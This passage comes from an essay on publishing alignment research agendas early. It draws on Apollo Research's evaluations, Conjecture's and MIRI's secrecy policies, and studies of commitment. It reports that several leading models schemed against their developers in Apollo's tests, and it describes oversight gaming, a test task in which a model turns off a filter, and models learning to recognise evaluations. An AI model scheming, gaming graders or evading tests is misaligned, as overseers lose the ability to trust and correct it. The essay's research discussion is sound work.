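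The team had tried to invent a new interpretability framework and technique in about nine months. The technique, called the Local Interaction Basis, re-describes a network's activity in terms of parts that matter to its computation and interact with few other parts. The results were mostly negative. Apollo Research concluded that it had moved to large models before it was confident about small artificial ones, and that the project's breadth had made it hard to check any piece separately. Scaling up early was one reason the project did not fail sooner.

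Apollo Research then tried a different approach, which breaks down a network's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) instead of its activity. When its *18-month update* came out in 2024, the team was testing this approach on small models designed to expose bad choices of method. It was also sharing work earlier and had found this beneficial.

The team published the method in January 2025. The LessWrong post, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, has 21 comments, almost twice as many as Apollo's original plan. One reader pointed to a related line of research, and an author agreed that the paper perhaps should have discussed it. Readers may find it easier to comment on a finished method than on a plan.

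By June 2025, Sharkey and two colleagues had moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. There, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey wrote *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced a successor to the original method because the original needed too much computing power and was too sensitive to its settings. In the AXRP interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey hoped that a version able to explain certain patterns in larger models was between three months and three years away. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, then extended the work to language models, and Sharkey shared the paper on LessWrong in May 2026.

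Apollo had not given up on the idea when these researchers left. Six months earlier, it had said it wanted to become a centre of interpretability research outside the big AI companies and was looking for a large funder for this. A lack of money could have contributed to the move, but there is no sign that public criticism did.

### Testing for the parts of deception

The behavioural arm followed the 2023 plan quite closely at first. In May 2024 Apollo built tests of two abilities it thought a scheming model would need: reasoning about itself and keeping track of what someone else knows. In one self-reasoning task, a model must write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter is scrambling the word, and turn off the filter. In a task about others' knowledge, a model might have to order supplies for a gender reveal party without letting the parent find out the baby's sex early.

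OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) soon included findings from these tests. Apollo judged that GPT-4o was probably incapable of catastrophic scheming, because it did poorly on tasks that required it to act and not just answer questions.

That December Apollo published tests of scheming itself. It gave models a goal, let them discover that their developers wanted something else, and checked whether they deceived or undermined the developers. Several leading models did. Apollo concluded that developers could no longer argue for their models' safety by claiming the models were unable to scheme. It planned to study next how much harm a scheming model could do, and then how to control one.

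Apollo now had data to test its 2023 idea. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of tests on 22 models. Apollo ran every test 100 times per model, at three difficulty levels that differed in how many hints the model received.

An early-warning, or precursor, test is useful if models do well on it before they are able to scheme. Apollo looked for a precursor score below which no model schemed much, trying 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that the claim was almost trivial. The easy precursor tests predicted scheming somewhat, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. This was because the hard tests tended to depend on a single odd insight, such as noticing the filter, and even very capable models scored zero. Apollo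 judged the tests clearly inadequate for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing directly for the dangerous ability wherever possible.

This is only moderate evidence against the 2023 plan, because Apollo described the analysis as less rigorous than a paper and it covers one set of tests for two abilities. The scheming tests may also be partly at fault. Precursor scores correlated strongly with a model's general ability (*r* = 0.816), while scheming scores correlated much less (*r* = 0.412, not statistically significant). Squaring these figures suggests that general ability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in precursor scores but only about a sixth of the variation in scheming scores. Apollo thought this fitted its view that the scheming tests partly measured models' inclination to scheme, which a test of ability would not predict.

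Finnveden had asked about this distinction in 2023. He thought that testing a model's inclinations might require testing its abilities, but not the reverse. Apollo now found it increasingly hard to separate the two in either direction. Taylor's worry about timing also proved reasonable. The two readers had noticed these weak points in a short comment thread, but Apollo acted on them because of its own data. Hobbhahn's LessWrong post sharing the negative result received 75 points and no comments.

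### From tests to a science of scheming

Apollo published its next agenda, *We Need a Science of Scheming*, in January 2026. The agenda aims to predict whether future models will scheme by finding out which causes of scheming get stronger as developers scale up training. Apollo starts with what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model works out what its graders want and aims to please them. It plans to measure this behavior, reproduce it in controlled training experiments, study how it changes with scale, and then apply the lessons to models with hidden goals.

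Apollo uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate the kind of trend it hopes to find. In this example, larger AI models predict their graders' judgments better, so gaming the graders is rewarded in more training tasks. If success in one task also makes a model more likely to attempt gaming in others, gaming could spread through most of its behaviour. The example is hypothetical, but it gives critics a mechanism to dispute, which CoEm's readers mostly lacked. Like the 2023 announcement, the agenda ends with a request for collaborators and recruits.

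Apollo Research said in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations had become its second priority because they cannot show what the next generation of models will do. It still runs evaluations, and now also sells tools for monitoring AI coding agents. In November 2026, Apollo reported on a four-month pilot in which six evaluators examined OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of its models. This is close to the external auditor role Apollo had hoped for in 2023.

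Outside critics had asked for something like the new agenda. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming to attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers assumed they would know success when they saw it. It objects that many scheming studies rely on elaborate fictional scenarios and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* said that finding one prompt that produces the behaviour is not enough, and that researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, under what conditions it occurs, and what mechanism produces it.

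Apollo's new questions are very similar to the critics', and the critics may have influenced them. But Apollo said it changed its questions because the models had changed. Its earlier tests had to spell out the conflict between the model's goal and its developers' wishes, because models rarely considered such conflicts unprompted. Newer models often consider who is overseeing them and what will be rewarded, so researchers can study how this reasoning arises naturally.

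The critics Apollo credited were people it had chosen. By April 2024 it had appointed three official advisers, Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo, after deciding that informal conversations with experts had not given it detailed enough feedback. It said that their advice had already helped and that it regretted not appointing them sooner.

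## Does publishing early lock researchers in or spread dangerous ideas?

Researchers can use early critique only if they are still willing and able to change the plan, and publishing the plan may make them less so. Public lock-in means that a plan is hard to drop because researchers have announced it and staff, funders or reputations now depend on it. This differs from premature commitment, which is settling on a direction before there is enough evidence to choose it. Researchers can commit prematurely without telling anyone, and publishing might even help them avoid it if a reader supplies the missing evidence.

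Publishing an agenda can commit researchers too early because they have to choose some problems and defend the choice, often before they have tried the alternatives. They may then stick with the original plan because they don't want to contradict what they have said in public, or because they have hired staff for it or taken money from funders who liked it.

Apollo's launch shows how staff and funders could come to depend on a research agenda. Apollo started with eight people, and Hobbhahn and colleagues expected such a large team to work well partly because everyone agreed on "this fairly concrete agenda". They thought the agenda needed engineers and hands-on researchers more than new ideas, and they used their launch post to seek funding to hire them. People hired to carry out an agenda may be less useful if it turns out to be wrong, and a donor who pays for that agenda can reasonably expect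 Apollo to follow it.

### Experiments on commitment

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) tested whether writing down an answer makes people less likely to give in to others. 101 students were given the easy task of picking which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and watched lights that supposedly showed three other people's answers. The experimenters controlled the lights and made all three answers wrong on two-thirds of the trials.

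Students who wrote nothing down went along with the wrong answer an average of 5.92 times out of 24 opportunities. The average was 3.90 for those who first wrote their own answer on a pad they wiped after each trial, and 1.38 for those who wrote their answers on a sheet they signed and handed in. Students who wrote on unsigned sheets and threw them away went along just as rarely, and Deutsch and Gerard guessed that these students had felt others could see what they had written.

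These groups had only 11 to 13 students each, and the students who stuck to their answers were right. Researchers who publish an agenda may be wrong, in which case the same stubbornness would hurt them. They also have months to reconsider instead of moments. The experiment makes it plausible that a permanent statement makes people harder to persuade, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a research group.

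*Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) studied a situation closer to a failing research plan. A company has finished 90% of a product when a competitor launches a better one, and the chief executive must decide whether to pay for the remaining 10%. In one experiment, 602 people learned what another participant had supposedly chosen, then decided how much of a small sum to entrust to that person. They entrusted 60% of it to someone who chose to finish the product and 47% to someone who chose to stop.

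In another experiment, 1,589 people chose for themselves whether to carry on. Some knew that a partner would see their choice and might reward it, while the others knew that the partner would not see it. Being watched had no detectable effect on how often people carried on (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have absorbed the expectation that they should persist.

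This is some evidence against the simplest account of public lock-in, that an audience makes people stick to a bad plan. But the experiment varied whether others saw the decision to continue, and nobody had announced the original plan. The participants also had no staff or funders to disappoint. Alignment researchers may not reward the same behaviour as the general public does. When Conjecture published its list of mistakes, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda praised its candour.

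It is also unclear how strongly people tend to invest more in a failing project that they chose themselves. Barry Staw first demonstrated this tendency, called escalation of commitment, in 1976. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) tried to repeat his result with 365 participants, but they instead invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for it. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* found that people were more likely to keep investing if they had made the first decision themselves than if a computer had made it, even when they knew the computer had chosen well. If personal responsibility causes the tendency, researchers who keep their plans secret face the same problem as those who publish them.

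### Conjecture's growth and change of direction

The anonymous critics of Conjecture worried more about its rapid hiring than about researchers' psychology. The company had grown from four people in late 2021 to at least 22, and they expected it to need major changes of direction within a few years. They argued that growth would take up managers' time, leave people stuck in the wrong project and encourage them to defend their favourite ideas. They thought this was worse for alignment research than for an ordinary start-up, because it is harder to tell whether a research direction is promising than whether customers want a product. They advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff until it had a direction that other alignment researchers found exciting.

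But Conjecture had already switched to cognitive emulation several months before the critique appeared. Its published agenda and size didn't prevent the switch, though many of its interpretability researchers then left. Funders don't always hold a group to its plan either. According to the critics, Conjecture turned more towards venture capital because it had largely failed to raise money from effective altruist funders.

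The critics' argument is about hiring too early. A company that hired eighteen people for a secret plan would have much the same problem. Publication makes the problem worse mainly by helping a group attract people and money before it knows whether its plan works.

### Registered Reports

Sometimes researchers want a commitment that is hard to escape. In a Registered Report, reviewers assess a study's plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal provisionally agrees to publish the study whatever the results. The researchers then can't choose the analysis that gives the most exciting result, and the journal can't reject the paper for having a dull one.

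*Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used this format to repeat earlier studies of how money or time already spent affects people's decisions. Several of the five reviewers who read the plan worried that, because participants did all three studies in one session, one study would influence their answers in the next (*Reply to decision letter #187*). The team doubled its planned sample to 1,212 people so that it could test for this. It also added questions to check that participants understood the task (*Reply to decision letter #187 R&R2*).

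Here criticism changed a plan while it was still easy to change, which is more than most public comments on alignment agendas have achieved. The reviewers had agreed to read the plan closely, and the researchers needed the journal's acceptance. But the reviewers' requests improved how the team answered a question it had already chosen. An alignment agenda usually needs criticism of the question as well. The researchers behind an agenda also expect to choose later experiments after seeing the results of earlier ones, and if they had to follow the original plan, they would lose the main benefit of the early experiments.

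Researchers could still register individual experiments within an agenda. If Apollo had registered its comparison of early-warning tests and scheming tests, for example, it would have had to decide in advance which thresholds counted, or how it would choose them. That would make sense for a test developers intend to rely on, but would probably be too restrictive for a first look at the data.

### Pressure to show results

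Publishing early can also change which projects people choose. In defending Conjecture, Marius Hobbhahn argued that if critics judge long-shot research by its early output, people will choose small, incremental projects, and alignment research will become "academia 2.0". He wanted critics to judge the process that produces the results. For example, he believed in ARC because its way of working made sense and might lead to something big, even though a cynic could complain that it had only come up with some nice ways of framing the problem.

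Rohin Shah asked how funders were supposed to make decisions on this basis. Anyone can claim to be pursuing a long shot, so supporters should give specific reasons to expect a particular team to succeed. The critics added that ARC's theory team had only three people and that Christiano had produced important work before founding it. They would also have been disappointed in ARC if it had employed ten times as many people and spent close to $10 million.

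Shah's point seems right, and a good agenda is one way to address it. It gives funders reasoning to judge before there are results, especially if the authors explain what would make them give up. The danger Hobbhahn described is greater when a group publishes a stream of rough findings without such an explanation, because readers have little else to judge.

Fear of being scooped is another reason for researchers to keep quiet. In his comment on Conjecture's retrospective, Nanda explained that academics may find their work much harder to publish if a rival publishes first, which can damage their careers. This discourages them from discussing partial results. He thought organisations outside academia had an advantage because most of their employees don't want academic careers. But he also admitted that he had tried to lower his bar for publishing rough work and had mostly procrastinated, so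 removing the fear of rivals may not be enough to get researchers to publish early.

### Conjecture's secrecy rules

An infohazard is information whose spread could cause harm. In alignment, the main worry is that research meant to make AI safer will reveal ways to make it more capable. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) deals with this by sorting projects into three levels. Only people on a written list can know about a secret project. A private project is open to particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation. Anyone can know about a public project.

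Under Conjecture's policy, any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret. Before a private project becomes public, everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Conjecture was considering Christiano and Wentworth, among others, as trusted outsiders.

The main reason for caution is that nobody can undo disclosure, which Conjecture's policy calls "No take-back-sies". A group that waits can still publish later. Conjecture also calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that they all do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

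Showing a plan to more readers also makes a leak more likely, by the same arithmetic that supports seeking many readers. If twenty readers each have a 5% chance of leaking a secret, there is a 64% chance that it gets out.

Conjecture counts even some modest disclosures as infohazards, such as revealing its interest in a published technique for training networks faster, because this draws attention to the technique. By that standard, an agenda could be dangerous even if it contained no new ideas.

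The costs of secrecy are clearest in the reaction to cognitive emulation, which readers struggled to evaluate because Conjecture had left out so much. The anonymous critics also objected that the policy concentrates knowledge in the chief executive, Connor Leahy. He has access to every secret, while other employees may not know that a project exists, so they can't tell him that the company's overall strategy is wrong or judge whether its work is adding to the danger. Conjecture reasoned that its leader should know everything it is working on, and that someone has to settle doubtful cases.

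LessWrong readers found more practical problems. One predicted that teams would wait months for a busy coordinator to let them consult someone who could have sped up the project. Secrecy can also produce a kind of lock-in. Another reader pointed out that everyone who knows a secret must agree before a wider group can hear it, so a secret becomes harder to share more widely as more people learn it.

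### MIRI's decision not to publish

MIRI had adopted a similar default four years earlier. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares announced that most of MIRI's results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

He argued that researchers can't easily predict whether an insight about alignment will also make AI more capable. The insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to guard against rounding errors but doesn't make a computer faster. MIRI could safely publish that kind of insight. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

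Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. At retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely and noticed how much effort they usually put into how their work would look to others. These are the researchers' own impressions, but they describe a real drawback of publishing that outside critics would not see.

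He also argued that unfinished work of this kind was little use to anyone else. He compared it to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. This explains why readers might gain little from an early draft, but not why their criticism would be of little use to the author.

Soares acknowledged that MIRI would receive less feedback. He also expected it to have more trouble recruiting, help other researchers less, find it harder to raise money, and spend time and goodwill on keeping secrets. He hoped to offset some of the difficulty in recruiting and was not very worried about helping others less, but he did not expect to offset the other drawbacks, including the lost feedback. He still thought MIRI's research would go significantly faster overall. Outsiders could hardly check that forecast without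 seeing the research.

Whether secrecy protects anyone depends partly on what other people can do with the information and whether they would discover it anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses this and warns that although revealing a software flaw often helps defenders, AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work. Publishing an agenda that exposes a weakness in safety tests may be fairly similar to revealing a software flaw, because developers can improve the tests. But they have no comparable fix once everyone knows a cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

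### Apollo's answer

Apollo faced a more specific charge, that testing models for dangerous abilities might itself be dangerous. Its researchers might accidentally create a deceptive model or publish a blueprint for one. Hobbhahn and colleagues called this concern plausible. They answered that the models of 2023 were not capable enough to cause the serious harms they feared, so the information was worth the risk, and they said they would regularly reconsider that judgment. They also planned to work in controlled settings. They compared testing for separate components of deception to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for an atomic bomb but can't build one.

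This is a reasonable answer to the fear of an accident, at least for the models of the time. It does less to address the fear that a published method could serve as a blueprint, because laboratory precautions don't limit what readers do with it. Apollo also kept open the option of testing for deception directly, and by the end of 2024 it was publishing tests of scheming itself.

To limit the spread of dangerous ideas, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) starts every new project at the most private level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify doing so. Apollo also removes sensitive details from what it publishes and promises never to actively train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour. Keeping projects private by default need not prevent a plan from being published, since Apollo published its agenda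 for a science of scheming within about two months of these rules.

Developers may train AI models on safety research that is published online. A model trained on a detailed account of how researchers plan to catch scheming might be better at recognising their tests. This is a reason to keep the details of some tests off the public web, but it applies much less to an agenda that only explains what the tests are for.

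### Sharing less, or with fewer people

Researchers can reduce some of these risks and still get criticism, for example by sending private drafts to named reviewers before posting anything. AE Studio, a software consultancy that was moving into alignment research, thanked fifteen outside reviewers for commenting on drafts of its agenda. It published ten ideas and asked readers to treat them as "evolving, first-pass best guesses" rather than as its official agenda. Readers who didn't want to comment in public could use a private form.

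Private drafts mainly reduce lock-in, because authors can drop an idea before announcing it. People also seem more willing to comment on a draft sent to them, as Adam Shimi found. But the authors choose the reviewers, who may share their assumptions, and nobody else learns which objections they ignored. Calling the published version a best guess may help authors change their minds later, much as students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment were less committed to answers they wrote on the erasable pad than to answers on a signed sheet. The label also gives critics a less definite claim to attack.

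When the method itself might be dangerous, a group can share the details with a few trusted people, as the anonymous critics suggested to Conjecture. Companies have considered similar arrangements for tests of whether AI could help someone misuse biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes several levels of disclosure, including one for trusted expert networks, and would allow wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it is safe.

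A small group is much less likely to leak than a large one. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, five people will all keep it 77% of the time, compared with 21% for thirty. But if each reader has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw, five readers will catch it only 23% of the time, compared with 64% for twenty. To match twenty readers, each of the five would need a chance of about 18%. Choosing experts could make up the difference, but it would exclude outsiders who might notice something all the experts take for granted.

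Researchers can also publish the problem and withhold the method. MIRI did this in 2018 when it announced that it was seeking an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, but gave no technical details. Readers could debate whether such an alternative was needed, but they couldn't tell whether MIRI's would work. Withholding the method reduces the risk of spreading a dangerous technique, but it does little to prevent lock-in, because staff and donors still know which problem the group has promised to solve.
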